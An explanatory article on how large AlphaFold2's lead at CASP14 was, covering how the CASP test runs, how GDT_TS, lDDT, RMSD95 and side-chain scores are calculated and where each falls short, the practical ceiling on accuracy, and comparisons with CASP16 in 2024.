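# How large was AlphaFold2's jump at CASP14? Scores, margins and years of progress

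## What CASP tests and how AlphaFold2 entered it

AlphaFold2 is a computer system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence laboratory with the same owner as Google, built it and in 2020 entered it in CASP14, the fourteenth round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. CASP is a blind test in which research teams predict the shapes of proteins whose structures nobody has published yet, and outside assessors compare the predictions with the structures laboratories find. DeepMind reported a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in its announcement, *AlphaFold* (2020). The score is roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places close to their true positions.

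Many observers saw AlphaFold2's CASP14 result as a leap of many years. DeepMind quoted Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, as saying it had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Scientific American's news report *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* used the phrase "gargantuan leap". Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist, wrote in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that DeepMind's entry two years earlier had stayed within the usual expectations of academic progress, but that this outcome was "very, very different". Converting these informed impressions into a number of years requires several decisions about what to count, and understanding those decisions requires knowing how CASP runs its test.

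### Proteins and their structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biochemists call each amino acid in the chain a residue. Every residue contributes the same few atoms to the backbone, which runs the length of the chain. Each kind of residue has a different side chain, a group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone. Each residue has exactly one backbone atom called the alpha carbon, so many accuracy scores use only that atom's position. In the cell, most chains fold into a compact shape, and the positions of all the atoms in that shape are the protein's structure.

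What a protein does depends largely on its shape, but finding that shape in a laboratory can take years and very expensive equipment. Protein sequences are easy to get because DNA specifies them. By DeepMind's count in 2020, databases held about 180 million protein sequences but only about 170,000 experimental structures. Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel lecture that the sequence should in principle fully determine the structure. If so, a good enough program could predict the missing structures from the sequences.

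Evolutionarily related proteins tend to fold alike, so if someone has already solved the structure of a protein's relative, a prediction program can use it as a template and adjust it. Before 2020, predictions were much less accurate for proteins with no relative of known structure.

### A round of CASP, step by step

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, and a round has taken place every two years since. Each round begins when experimenters tell the organisers about protein structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not released. For CASP14, 39 experimental groups from 15 countries did this, according to the organisers' overview of the round, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021). The organisers then release each protein's sequence as a target. CASP's timetable set the release of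 the first targets for 18 May 2020, a month late because of Covid-19, and the end of the regular season for 21 August.

Two kinds of entrant receive the targets: servers and human groups. A server is an automatic program that must return its predictions within 72 hours, and CASP's *Registration Instructions* forbid any human intervention in that time. A human group usually has three weeks and may use any mix of human knowledge and machine methods. Human groups may also start from the servers' predictions, which the organisers release in stages over the six days after the server deadline. One of the leading entries on the difficult targets refined the output of another laboratory's server, as Kinch, Pei and colleagues (2021) report in *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round*.

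An entrant may submit up to five predictions, called models, for a target, and marks one of them as model 1. The first-model score is what a user would get by relying on that choice, while the best-of-five score is that of whichever model turned out closest to the true structure. Published figures use both, and comparing one entrant's best-of-five score with another's first-model score would distort the gap between them.

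AlphaFold2's mean score differs by less than a point between its first models and the best of five. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports means of 88.01 for the first models, 88.81 for the best of five and 87.32 for all five together. It also reports that ranking the models by the system's own confidence captured 86% of the possible gain, but its averages do not support that figure. Ranking gained 0.69 points over the average model, and a perfect ranking would have gained 1.49, so the share is about 46%.

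Once the experimental structures are available, independent assessors evaluate the predictions. They may not compete in the part of CASP that they judge. They may introduce new measures, but where possible they also apply those of the previous round, so that readers can see how a change of measure affects the results. For the difficult targets of CASP14, the assessors ranked entrants on their first models. When Kinch and colleagues repeated the ranking with best models, only the sixth and seventh entrants swapped places.

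Nobody could have known the answers for some CASP14 targets in advance, because the structures had not yet been solved. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that experimenters solved three difficult structures only with the help of models submitted to CASP14. There was one known leak, a preprint describing the structure of a large viral protein. Kinch, Kryshtafovych and Grishin (2020) note in their conference slides, *Target Classification in the 14th Round of the Critical Assessment*, that interest in the preprint rose fivefold within a week. A description of a structure gives far less information than its atomic coordinates, and the leak concerned only one protein, though that protein supplied many of the targets.

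### The size of CASP14 and the units it scores

Ninety-seven research groups from 19 countries tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions. Some of these were for tasks other than predicting the shape of single proteins, such as predicting how proteins fit together. CASP's *TS Analysis*, the official ranking for single-protein structure, lists 146 entries, and several laboratories appear more than once. For instance, two entries named after David Baker's laboratory placed second and third.

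CASP14 had far fewer proteins than predictions. It had 68 targets for single-protein (tertiary) structure, and nine of them were pieces of a single viral RNA polymerase of more than 2,000 residues, the protein in the leaked preprint. The organisers split it up before release because they feared the pandemic would leave them short of targets.

CASP scores most large proteins in parts. Many consist of two or more domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently and can sit at different angles to one another. If a prediction is compared with the experimental structure as a single rigid shape, a wrong angle between two domains lowers the score even when both domains are excellent. The assessors therefore divide targets into evaluation units, of which CASP14 had 96. Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues (2021) explain how they divided the targets in *Target classification in the 14th round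 of the critical assessment*. They plotted each group's score on the whole protein against its score on the separate domains. They split the target if groups did clearly better on the separate domains, and kept it whole if the scores were similar and a template with the same arrangement existed. They also split proteins whose relatives have more than one arrangement, since a predictor cannot tell from the sequence alone which one the experiment captured.

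These decisions affect scores. For one target, part of the tail of a virus that infects bacteria, the assessors scored four domains as a single unit, and the best score from any group was 77.1. The best scores on two portions of that unit, scored separately, were 88.0 and 89.6. Kinch and colleagues kept more domains together in CASP14 than earlier practice would have, and they judge that this lowered accuracy and made the round harder. If anything, the change makes the gain since 2018 look slightly smaller than it was.

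Each evaluation unit also belongs to one of four classes of difficulty:

- TBM-easy (27 units): a known structure can serve directly as a template.
- TBM-hard (31 units): a template exists, but it is a more distant relative and harder to use.
- FM/TBM (15 units): known structures bear only a remote resemblance to the target.
- FM (23 units): the target has no detectable relative of known structure.

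TBM stands for template-based modelling and FM for free modelling. According to the review *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random is on average easier to predict than most CASP targets, including those in the easier TBM classes.

AlphaFold2's figures cover 92 of the 96 units because the organisers sent four of the easier targets only to servers. Every human group's average therefore excludes those four. The class counts in the conference slides add up to 92 and differ from the full list only in having four fewer TBM-easy units.

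### AlphaFold2 as an entrant

DeepMind registered AlphaFold2 as a human group, number 427, and submitted no server predictions. Despite the label, it ran more like a server with someone watching it than a team of experts adjusting structures by hand for three weeks. Jumper and colleagues describe a weekly rota in which one researcher at a time ran the system and inspected its output. A prediction took less than a day, usually much less, so AlphaFold2 could have met the 72-hour limit for servers. They list the protein's sequence, the sequences of related proteins and the known structures of relatives as inputs, but not other groups' server models.

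The team intervened on a few targets, in three cases substantially. One target was a transporter, a protein that opens alternately to the inside and the outside of the cell. AlphaFold2's five models were nearly identical and all showed the same state. The researchers got AlphaFold2 to produce the other state by removing most of the related sequences and supplying templates in that state. They submitted models of both states, and their third model matched the experiment better than any other submission.

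The large viral polymerase needed more work. For some of its pieces, the team found few related sequences when searching with the piece alone, but many more with the full sequence. The system had trained on shorter stretches of protein, however, and partly failed when folding the whole chain at once. The team therefore predicted the pieces separately, using the sequences from the full search, and then used some of those predictions as templates for the full chain. The submitted predictions scored an average of 85.4 over the nine pieces, compared with 67.4 for the original piece-by-piece predictions. The third case was ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, for which the first search found only 19 related sequences. The team added a few more, ran a variant of the network several times and selected models using the system's confidence estimate.

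Manual intervention raised the average first-model score across all units by 1.14 points, compared with the automatic system as it stood when each target was released. Without it, AlphaFold2 would have averaged about 87 instead of 88. By the end of the round, DeepMind had retrained the network on longer stretches of protein, and compared with that version, the interventions raised the average by only 0.01 points. AlphaFold2's entry in the human category therefore explains very little of its result and does not make a comparison with the servers unfair.

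Jumper and colleagues call AlphaFold2 "entirely different" from AlphaFold, DeepMind's 2018 entry, which also came first in its round. AlphaFold predicted the distances between pairs of residues, and a separate step turned those distances into a shape. AlphaFold2's network produces the three-dimensional coordinates itself. Kryshtafovych and colleagues list three further changes: DeepMind replaced the network's convolutions, a technique from image recognition, with a mechanism called attention, built some of the geometry of proteins into the design, and had the network estimate its own error for each residue.

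### What the size of the jump depends on

How big that step looks depends on four choices, one of which is the measure. The same predictions can yield a score out of 100, a typical error in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, about the size of a small atom), or a number of standard deviations above the average entry. A lead can look moderate on one of these scales and enormous on another.

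The score also depends on which targets are counted. DeepMind reported a median of 92.4 over all targets and 87.0 on free-modelling targets. But earlier methods did so much worse without templates that the improvement over them may well be larger on the free-modelling targets, despite the lower score.

The size of AlphaFold2's jump also depends on whether it is compared with the second-best group of 2020, the best entry of 2018, or the limit set by experimental error. The rival groups of 2020 had improved since 2018. They had had two years to learn from the 2018 AlphaFold, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues find that other groups had overtaken it by CASP14.

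Finally, converting AlphaFold2's gain into years requires dividing it by the earlier rate of progress. AlQuraishi tried something similar after the 2018 round in *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, where he expressed DeepMind's first result in units of one CASP's worth of improvement. He told readers to take the unit "with a mountainful of salt", because it rested on only the last few rounds and because the difficulty of free-modelling targets varies from round to round. The problem is worse for AlphaFold2 because progress in 2018 was unusually fast. Including that year gives a higher rate than stopping in 2016, so the same gain in points converts into fewer years.

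## GDT_TS, the score behind the headline figure

DeepMind's median of 92.4 is a GDT_TS score, short for "global distance test, total score". Li, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (2016) that CASP assessors have used this measure since 1998. This long use makes it the natural scale for comparing AlphaFold2 with earlier methods. It uses only the positions of the alpha carbons, so it does not directly assess the side chains.

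### Computing the score

The calculation begins with a superposition, which means rotating and shifting the predicted structure, without bending it, until it lies over the experimental one. For a cutoff of 1 Å, the task is to find the superposition that brings as many alpha carbons as possible within 1 Å of their experimental positions. The percentage of residues that fall within the cutoff is P1. The same search at 2, 4 and 8 Å gives P2, P4 and P8, and each search may end with a different superposition. The score is the plain average of the four percentages:

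GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Programs find the superpositions by repeated fitting. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes a procedure that largely follows LGA, the program CASP uses. The procedure fits a short stretch of the chain, applies the same movement to the whole prediction, and collects every residue that now lies within the cutoff. It then refits on that set and repeats until the set stops changing. It does this from many starting stretches and keeps the largest set.

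Take a protein of 100 residues, so that counts and percentages are the same:

| Cutoff | Residues within it | Used in GDT_TS | Used in GDT_HA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Å | 40 | no | yes |
| 1 Å | 70 | yes | yes |
| 2 Å | 88 | yes | yes |
| 4 Å | 96 | yes | yes |
| 8 Å | 99 | yes | no |
| **Average** | | **88.25** | **73.5** |

GDT_HA is the high-accuracy version of the score. CASP introduced it in its seventh round, in 2006, to detect small but real improvements among models that were already good, according to the overview of that round, *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*. It replaces the 8 Å cutoff with one of 0.5 Å and keeps the other three, so the gap between the two scores is a quarter of the difference between P8 and P0.5. In this example, the gap is (99 − 40) / 4, or 14.75 points, which is typical. Li and colleagues found that GDT_HA is usually 10 to 20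 points below GDT_TS for the same model. The same prediction can therefore have a GDT_TS in the high eighties and a GDT_HA in the low seventies.

### What a given score means

AlQuraishi gives a rough guide to the scores in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. Random predictions score about 20, a model with the right overall shape about 50, and one with an accurate topology about 70. Topology here means the arrangement of the helices and strands and the order in which the chain connects them. Scores rise above 90 when the small details are also right. Scores below 20 are rare because the search keeps the most favourable overlap it can find, and even in a random model some residues will land within 4 or 8 Å by luck.

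The GDT_TS cutoff between a wrong fold and a correct one is a convention. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider the fold usually correct above 50, while Kinch and colleagues counted a topology as correct above 45. *Predicting residue‐specific qualities of individual protein models using residual neural networks* classes models at 40 or below as bad and those at 60 or above as good. The choice of cutoff can matter a great deal for older methods, which produced many models in the forties and fifties, but it hardly matters for AlphaFold2, whose first models scored above 70 on 33 of the 38 difficult units.

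The best models of 2018 had already passed all of these thresholds on average. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the trend line for these models above 60 even for the hardest targets. The field could therefore predict a correct fold for most proteins before AlphaFold2 existed. AlphaFold2's improvement was mostly higher on the scale, between a correct fold and a correct structure. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, a review by researchers who supplied one of the CASP14 targets, defines a correct structure as one that scores about 80 and is correct in most details.

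Two models with very different errors can both score 50. In one, half the residues are almost perfectly placed and the other half are more than 8 Å off, so all four percentages are 50. In the other, every residue is about 3 Å off, in various directions. None falls within 1 or 2 Å and all fall within 4 and 8 Å, so the percentages again average 50. A biologist interested in the good half of the first model could use it with some confidence, but the second model is mediocre everywhere.

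Many biologists are more familiar with root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), a typical error in ångströms. It is the square root of the average squared distance between each atom and its true position. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that, counting all residues, a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of about 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å. Individual models can differ from these figures. One prediction by David Baker's group for a 100-residue target had a GDT_TS of 75.5, yet Kinch and colleagues report an RMSD of only 2.1 Å over 99% of the structure.

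GDT_TS and RMSD convert only loosely because RMSD squares each error, which gives large errors much more weight. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 residues are 1 Å off and a loose tail of five residues is 10 Å off. With the superposition held fixed, the RMSD is 2.4 Å. If the tail is 20 Å off instead, the RMSD rises to 4.6 Å. GDT_TS is 95 in both cases. For most of CASP's history, many models had at least one badly misplaced segment, so GDT_TS was the more informative measure. By CASP14, the best models were close enough to experiment for either measure to work.

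### Why ten points are not always the same size of improvement

The same tolerance of large errors makes the scale uneven. If one superposition served for all four cutoffs, GDT_TS would be the average of the residues' individual scores. A residue would score 100 if it lay within 1 Å of its true position, 75 between 1 and 2 Å, 50 between 2 and 4 Å, 25 between 4 and 8 Å, and 0 beyond 8 Å. Halving a residue's error from 6 Å to 3 Å would add 25 points to its score, as would halving it from 3 Å to 1.5 Å or from 1.5 Å to 0.75 Å. Over this range, equal gains in points resemble equal percentage cuts in error more than equal cuts in ångströms.

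Improvements outside the range don't raise the score. Reducing a residue's error from 30 Å to 10 Å would add nothing, and neither would reducing it from 0.9 Å to 0.3 Å. Progress among very poor predictions can therefore go unrecorded.

With only four cutoffs, GDT_TS can also jump when errors change slightly. In an extreme case, a model with every residue 2.1 Å off would score 50, and one with every residue 1.9 Å off would score 75. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* treats GDT_TS as an estimate of the area under a curve that plots the percentage of residues within every possible cutoff, and argues that four points are too few for a reliable estimate. Real models have errors of many sizes, which smooths out most of these jumps, and averaging over dozens of targets smooths them further. The objection therefore matters more for a single model's score than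 for AlphaFold2's average.

The example model falls 11.75 points short of 100. The 30 residues outside the 1 Å cutoff account for 7.5 of those points, and the three wider cutoffs together account for 4.25. To score much higher, a method would have to slightly shift alpha carbons that are already within 2 Å of their targets. GDT_HA leaves more room for improvement for models this accurate.

Finding the right fold and getting its details right are different problems, and AlQuraishi expected the second to take longer. After the 2018 round, he thought the median score would reach between 70 and 90 in about four years, but he did not expect most targets to pass 90 until the late 2020s.

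Small differences between individual models can also be noise, because proteins move and an experimental structure is a snapshot or an average. Li and colleagues estimated the effect by replacing single experimental structures with sets of slightly different ones and scoring the same predictions against each. For structures from X-ray crystallography, which infers atomic positions from how a crystal scatters X-rays, the standard deviation of the score was at most 0.3 points. For nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which usually examines proteins in solution, it was at most 1.23 points. A difference of less than about 0.6 points between two predictions of the same crystal structure therefore means little. Scores for short proteins vary more, since one misplaced residue lowers the score by two points in a chain of 50 but by only half a point in a chain of 200. These effects can change the order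 of two close competitors, but they are far too small to explain a lead like AlphaFold2's.

### How high a score can realistically go

A score of 100 would require every alpha carbon to lie within 1 Å of its position in the experimental structure, which itself contains errors. Kryshtafovych and colleagues put the practical limit at about 90, based on trend lines from earlier CASP rounds that plot the accuracy of the best models against target difficulty. Those lines met the axis at about 90 for the easiest targets, which could be modelled largely from a close template. The organisers therefore treated a score above 90 as competitive with experiment, and about two thirds of the CASP14 targets had a model that reached it.

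This is a rather weak argument for a ceiling. The old lines show what the old methods achieved on easy targets, and those methods may have had faults. The CASP14 line starts at about 95, so 90 cannot have been a strict limit.

A more direct test is to compare experiments with each other. Li and colleagues took 1,706 proteins that crystallographers had solved in several crystal forms, where the molecules pack together differently, and computed GDT_TS between structures of the same protein. Every protein's lowest score was above 95, and most of those lowest scores were about 99. The comparison somewhat favors high scores, because it used the highest-resolution structure for each form and left out segments that had moved a great deal. Still, good crystal structures of the same protein score far above 90 against each other, so measurement error alone cannot explain a ceiling at 90.

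Some of the shortfall comes from things the predictors did not know. A protein in a crystal touches its neighbours, and the contact can push a loop into a position it would not otherwise take. Daniel Rigden, one of the CASP14 assessors, examined seven targets on which the best models differed from experiment in small regions. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 64 of the 105 residues involved lay close to such contacts. This suggests that the contacts caused some of the differences, but loops on a protein's surface are more likely to touch a neighbour anyway. The count would be more informative alongside the same count for similar loops that the models got right.

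AlphaFold2's model of the coronavirus protein ORF8 scored 87.0, which is below the usual threshold for experimental accuracy. Kinch and colleagues found that its less accurate residues included the end of the chain and two loops where two copies of the protein meet. They concluded that the model was still near a "theoretical upper boundary", because doing better would have required knowledge of the crystal.

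Agreement also depends on the quality of the experiment. It was lower for blurrier X-ray structures and for those from cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, and two of the worst scores in the round were for NMR structures. The highest achievable score therefore varies by protein. It is above 95 for a rigid protein in a sharp crystal structure, and possibly well below 90 for one whose shape depends on its binding partners.

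A high score also does not guarantee that every atom is in the right place. CASP's 2020 press release described the differences that remain at scores above 90 as about the size of experimental errors and artefacts. Helliwell, a protein crystallographer, responded in *DeepMind and CASP14* that this needed to be assessed case by case and atom by atom. *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*, which covers the 2022 round, partly supports his caution. It found that the remaining mismatches tended to occur at crystal contacts, at interfaces between chains and in mobile regions, and were not necessarily prediction errors. But it also found room for improvement in the side chains, including those buried inside the protein, where neighbouring molecules are a less obvious explanation.

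### What happened four years later

If AlphaFold2 was already near the ceiling in 2020, later methods should have gained little on GDT_TS. At CASP16 in 2024, CASP's Prediction Center ranked an automatic entry called Yang-Server first, with an average of 87.6 over 84 domains. AlphaFold2's first models had averaged 88.0 in 2020. By 2024 DeepMind had released AlphaFold2 and a public server for its successor, AlphaFold3, and most entrants built on one or the other.

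However, the two averages come from different sets of proteins, and the later set may well have been harder. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, explain that single proteins had become relatively easy to predict, so many of the 2024 targets came from complexes of several molecules. Proteins in complexes often change shape when they bind. Larger units also tend to score lower because GDT_TS doesn't adjust for length, and a slight bend in the middle of a long chain moves its ends far from their true positions.

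A later result from AlphaFold2 also suggests that harder targets partly offset better methods, and that the near-identical averages of 88.0 and 87.6 understate the progress. In 2024, an entry running ColabFold, a public server based on AlphaFold2, averaged 84.0 on the 69 domains it attempted, four points below DeepMind's 2020 entry. That drop is not a clean measure of difficulty, because DeepMind's entry had its own sequence searches and some human help.

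The average also depends on which domains are included. The entry in fifth place averaged 88.3, more than the winner, but on only 69 domains. The number of units in the round also varies by source. The Prediction Center's table has 84, Yuan and colleagues define 74 for the main phase, and the organisers' overview uses 54, most of them whole proteins. Given these differences, a gap of 0.4 points between two rounds is meaningless.

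Comparing methods on the same targets avoids the problem. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, find that ColabFold and AlphaFold3 had the same median score in 2024. AlphaFold3 had the higher average because it produced fewer bad models, and the two systems' scores differed by more than ten points on seven targets. Yang-Server's advantage over AlphaFold3 also came from producing fewer bad models. Four years of work had barely raised the GDT_TS score for a typical protein.

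The overview also compares the best model from any group across three rounds. In 2020 the median was above 90 and the average just below it. Both rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024, which the organisers read as "saturation in possible agreement". Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also see barely any room for improvement in the backbone. The average has a little more room to rise than the median because the worst models can still improve.

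AlphaFold2's average of 88 was therefore probably within a few points of the highest score any method could have achieved on the CASP14 targets. Earlier entrants, scoring in the forties or sixties, had far more room to improve. Anyone converting AlphaFold2's gain into years of progress has to decide whether to rescale the scores first to account for this limit.

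## How large the lead is on lDDT, RMSD and side-chain measures

GDT_TS scores only a prediction's alpha carbons. Other atoms make up almost 90% of a protein model, according to *lDDT Local Distance Difference Test*, a help page from the public modelling service SWISS-MODEL. GDT_TS also requires a rigid superposition, and its widest cutoff gives credit for residues up to 8 Å out of place. AlphaFold2 still comes first on measures without these limitations, but the apparent size of its lead depends on the measure.

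### lDDT, a score without superposition

The local distance difference test, lDDT, compares distances within the prediction to the same distances within the experimental structure, so there is no need to lay one over the other. Mariani, Biasini and colleagues (2013), in *lDDT*, define the calculation as follows:

1. In the experimental structure, list every pair of atoms that lie less than 15 Å apart and belong to different residues. This 15 Å limit is the inclusion radius.
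2. Measure the distance between the same two atoms in the prediction. The distance counts as preserved if it matches the experimental one to within a set tolerance. If the prediction lacks either atom, the distance counts as lost.
3. Find the percentage of distances preserved at tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å.
4. Average the four percentages.

The standard version of lDDT uses all atoms, including those in the side chains, while lDDT-Cα uses only the alpha carbons. Mariani and colleagues found that models with an entirely wrong fold still score about 20, because some short distances are correct in any realistic protein chain. Even excellent models score below 100 because side chains on the surface move about.

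lDDT can also penalize physically impossible chemistry. If a side chain has badly distorted bonds or overlaps another atom, all of its distances count as not preserved. If the fault is in the backbone, all of the residue's distances count as not preserved. One model from the 2010 round had a GDT_HA of 81.4, but this penalty lowered its lDDT from 68.2 to 57.1.

lDDT differs from GDT_TS mainly when a protein bends at a hinge. Suppose a model predicts two domains of 100 residues each perfectly but sets them at the wrong angle, so that superposing one domain leaves every residue of the other more than 8 Å from its true position. At each cutoff, the best superposition covers one domain, or 50% of the residues, so GDT_TS is 50.

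Counting only alpha carbons keeps the lDDT calculation simple. Suppose each domain contains 2,500 pairs less than 15 Å apart, and another 200 such pairs span the boundary between the domains. The model preserves all 5,000 distances inside the domains at every tolerance. Even if it loses all 200 across the boundary, its lDDT-Cα is 5,000 / 5,200, or about 96 out of 100. Domains that pack closely together share more pairs, and with 1,000 across the boundary the score would fall to 83, which seems fair for a model that gets a large contact surface wrong.

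Mariani and colleagues checked this property on the 2010 round's predictions for proteins with several domains, comparing whole-protein scores with an average over separately scored domains. The two agreed rather poorly for an all-atom score that uses superposition (R² = 0.58). They agreed much better for lDDT (R² = 0.89), even though the program was not given the domain boundaries.

AlphaFold2's model of CASP14 target T1091, which has four domains joined by flexible loops, resembles the hinge example. In *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14*, Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) report a GDT_HA of 52 for the whole model but between 81 and 90 for the separate domains.

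CASP already removes most of this effect by scoring evaluation units separately. For CASP14, lDDT is therefore mainly useful for checking that AlphaFold2's lead does not depend on superposition or on where the assessors divided the proteins.

CASP has not published average lDDT scores by group for 2020. Its group rankings use either GDT_TS or the assessors' formula, and the lDDT results are available only as data files in its download area. However, Kinch and colleagues ranked the entrants on the 38 difficult units with each of 20 separate scores. lDDT and 14 of the other scores put the same seven groups on top as the official formula did, and the changes they describe for the remaining five scores affected only fifth to seventh place. AlphaFold2's first place therefore does not depend on superposition, but the ranking does not show how large its lead on lDDT was.

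### pLDDT is an estimate, not a result

lDDT is easy to confuse with pLDDT, or predicted lDDT, the confidence estimate that AlphaFold2 produces for each residue and that DeepMind used to rank its models. It involves no comparison with experiment. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain that they trained the network to predict the true lDDT-Cα, so pLDDT concerns the backbone and not the side chains.

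AlphaFold2's estimate of its own accuracy, pLDDT, is good on average. Across 10,795 protein chains not in the training data, a pLDDT of 90 corresponded to a true lDDT-Cα of about 89. But the correlation was 0.76, so the estimate for a single chain can be far off.

The viral polymerase in CASP14 shows why pLDDT cannot replace a measured score. In their account of DeepMind's entry, Jumper and colleagues report that the submitted models, which came from the full-chain prediction, had a lower average pLDDT than the improved piece-by-piece models (76.9 against 85.2) but were more accurate, with an average GDT_TS of 85.4 against 81.6. Much of the mismatch arises because pLDDT in a long chain also reflects doubt about how the pieces fit together, which does not affect the GDT_TS of a single piece.

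### RMSD over 95% of residues

Because a few badly placed residues can dominate RMSD, Jumper and colleagues used a trimmed version, RMSD95, for their main comparison in *Nature*. They superpose the two structures using all the alpha carbons, keep the 95% that fit best, and superpose again using only those. RMSD95 is the RMSD of the residues kept after five rounds. In the earlier example of a model with a loose tail of five residues in 100, trimming lowers the RMSD from 2.4 Å to 1 Å.

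The worst 5% is trimmed because some apparent errors are artefacts of the crystal structure, though Jumper and colleagues acknowledge that it will sometimes contain real modelling errors. The 95% cutoff is a convention, and the same reasoning would justify a slightly different one.

They report these medians for the CASP14 domains, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| RMSD95 | AlphaFold2 | Next best entry | Ratio |
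|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone (alpha carbons) | 0.96 Å (0.85–1.16) | 2.8 Å (2.7–4.0) | 2.9 |
| All atoms | 1.5 Å (1.2–1.6) | 3.5 Å (3.1–4.2) | 2.3 |

AlphaFold2's typical backbone error was less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), while the next best entry's was about twice that width.

The intervals come from recalculating each median 10,000 times on random resamples of the domains. They are far enough apart that luck in the choice of targets cannot explain the lead, but the size of the lead is less certain. Dividing opposite ends of the two backbone intervals gives ratios from 2.3 to 4.7, though a proper interval for the ratio would probably be narrower. "About three times as accurate" is a fair summary of the backbone result, as long as the measure is named.

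Dropping the worst 5% of residues may increase the ratio somewhat. It helps most when a good model has errors in only a few residues, such as a misplaced loop or chain end, and changes little when errors are spread along the whole chain. The errors in AlphaFold2's models were probably more often confined to a few residues.

Trimming also helps explain why other sources give AlphaFold2 a larger error. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* equates its average GDT_TS of 88 with a backbone RMSD of about 1.5 Å. That figure is converted from an average score, whereas 0.96 Å is a median with the worst residues removed, so the two are compatible. Comparing AlphaFold2 with an older method requires using the same version of RMSD for both.

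RMSD95 is still sensitive to errors at the hinges between domains, because a misplaced domain usually contains much more than 5% of a protein's residues. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 recently released protein chains without a close template, scoring each chain whole. The median backbone RMSD95 was 1.46 Å, about 50% higher than on the CASP14 domains. Errors in how domains fit together probably account for part of the increase, although the two sets also contained different proteins.

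### Why stricter cutoffs widen the lead

Pereira and colleagues, who assessed high-accuracy modelling at CASP14, used GDT_HA, which replaces the 8 Å cutoff in GDT_TS with a 0.5 Å one. AlphaFold2's first models had a median GDT_HA of 78, with medians of about 80 in all four difficulty classes. On free-modelling targets, AlphaFold2 scored nearly twice as high as its closest rivals, two entries from David Baker's laboratory with medians just above 40. The laboratory's automatic server had a median of about 30.

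The effect of the stricter cutoff depends on how good the rival model is. The first column below is the 100-residue example from the previous section, and the other two are invented rivals:

| | Accurate model | Right fold, rough details | Mostly wrong fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.5 Å | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| Within 1 Å | 70 | 25 | 8 |
| Within 2 Å | 88 | 55 | 18 |
| Within 4 Å | 96 | 80 | 35 |
| Within 8 Å | 99 | 95 | 60 |
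| **GDT_TS** | 88.25 | 63.75 | 30.25 |
| **GDT_HA** | 73.5 | 42.5 | 16 |

The accurate model scores 24.5 points higher than the rough one on GDT_TS and 31 points higher on GDT_HA. The two are almost level at the 8 Å cutoff but 30 points apart at 0.5 Å. The accurate model's lead over the mostly wrong model is about 58 points on either score, because even the 8 Å cutoff separates a good fold from a bad one.

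Kinch and colleagues found that Baker's two entries, among AlphaFold2's best rivals in 2020, had the right topology for 74% and almost 80% of the difficult units. When they re-ranked the groups with a formula from the previous CASP round that includes GDT_HA and lDDT, AlphaFold2 stood out further from the other leading groups.

Pereira and colleagues tested whether AlphaFold2's models were accurate enough for molecular replacement, a technique in which crystallographers use an approximate model to work out a structure from X-ray data. An automated procedure solved 30 of 32 cases with the models, 26 of them without trimming. A single domain from the four-domain T1091 solved one more. In the remaining case, the model was decent, with a GDT_HA of 75.6, but the X-ray data were low-resolution and the crystal's repeating unit held six copies of the protein. The team ran this procedure only on AlphaFold2's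 models, so the results don't measure its lead over other groups.

### Side chains

Side chains matter to biologists because they line the pockets where drugs, metals and other molecules bind. CASP's GDC_SC score works like GDT_TS but uses one chosen atom in each side chain. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* describes it as a weighted average over ten cutoffs, from 0.5 to 5 Å.

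Kinch and colleagues compared side chains on seven difficult targets with crystal structures sharp enough, at about 2 Å resolution or better, to show them clearly. In each row, the rival is the group with the next highest GDC_SC:

| Target | Rival | GDT_TS, AlphaFold2 | GDT_TS, rival | GDC_SC, AlphaFold2 | GDC_SC, rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1065s2 | Baker | 98.5 | 96.2 | 71.5 | 60.0 |
| T1046s1 | Baker | 97.2 | 80.9 | 60.6 | 30.3 |
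| T1082 | MESHI | 95.3 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 26.2 |
| T1049 | Baker | 93.1 | 71.3 | 65.1 | 34.5 |
| T1074 | laufer_ros | 89.8 | 60.6 | 57.0 | 16.7 |
| T1090 | Baker | 89.0 | 68.1 | 60.2 | 29.5 |
| T1064 | PerezLab_Gators | 87.0 | 33.2 | 59.9 | 11.3 |
| **Average** | | 92.8 | 68.6 | 62.6 | 29.8 |

AlphaFold2's average lead grows from 24 points on GDT_TS to 33 on GDC_SC, or from about 1.4 to 2.1 as a ratio. The effect is clearest on the first target, where Baker's model was only 2.3 points behind AlphaFold2's on the backbone but 11.5 points behind on side chains.

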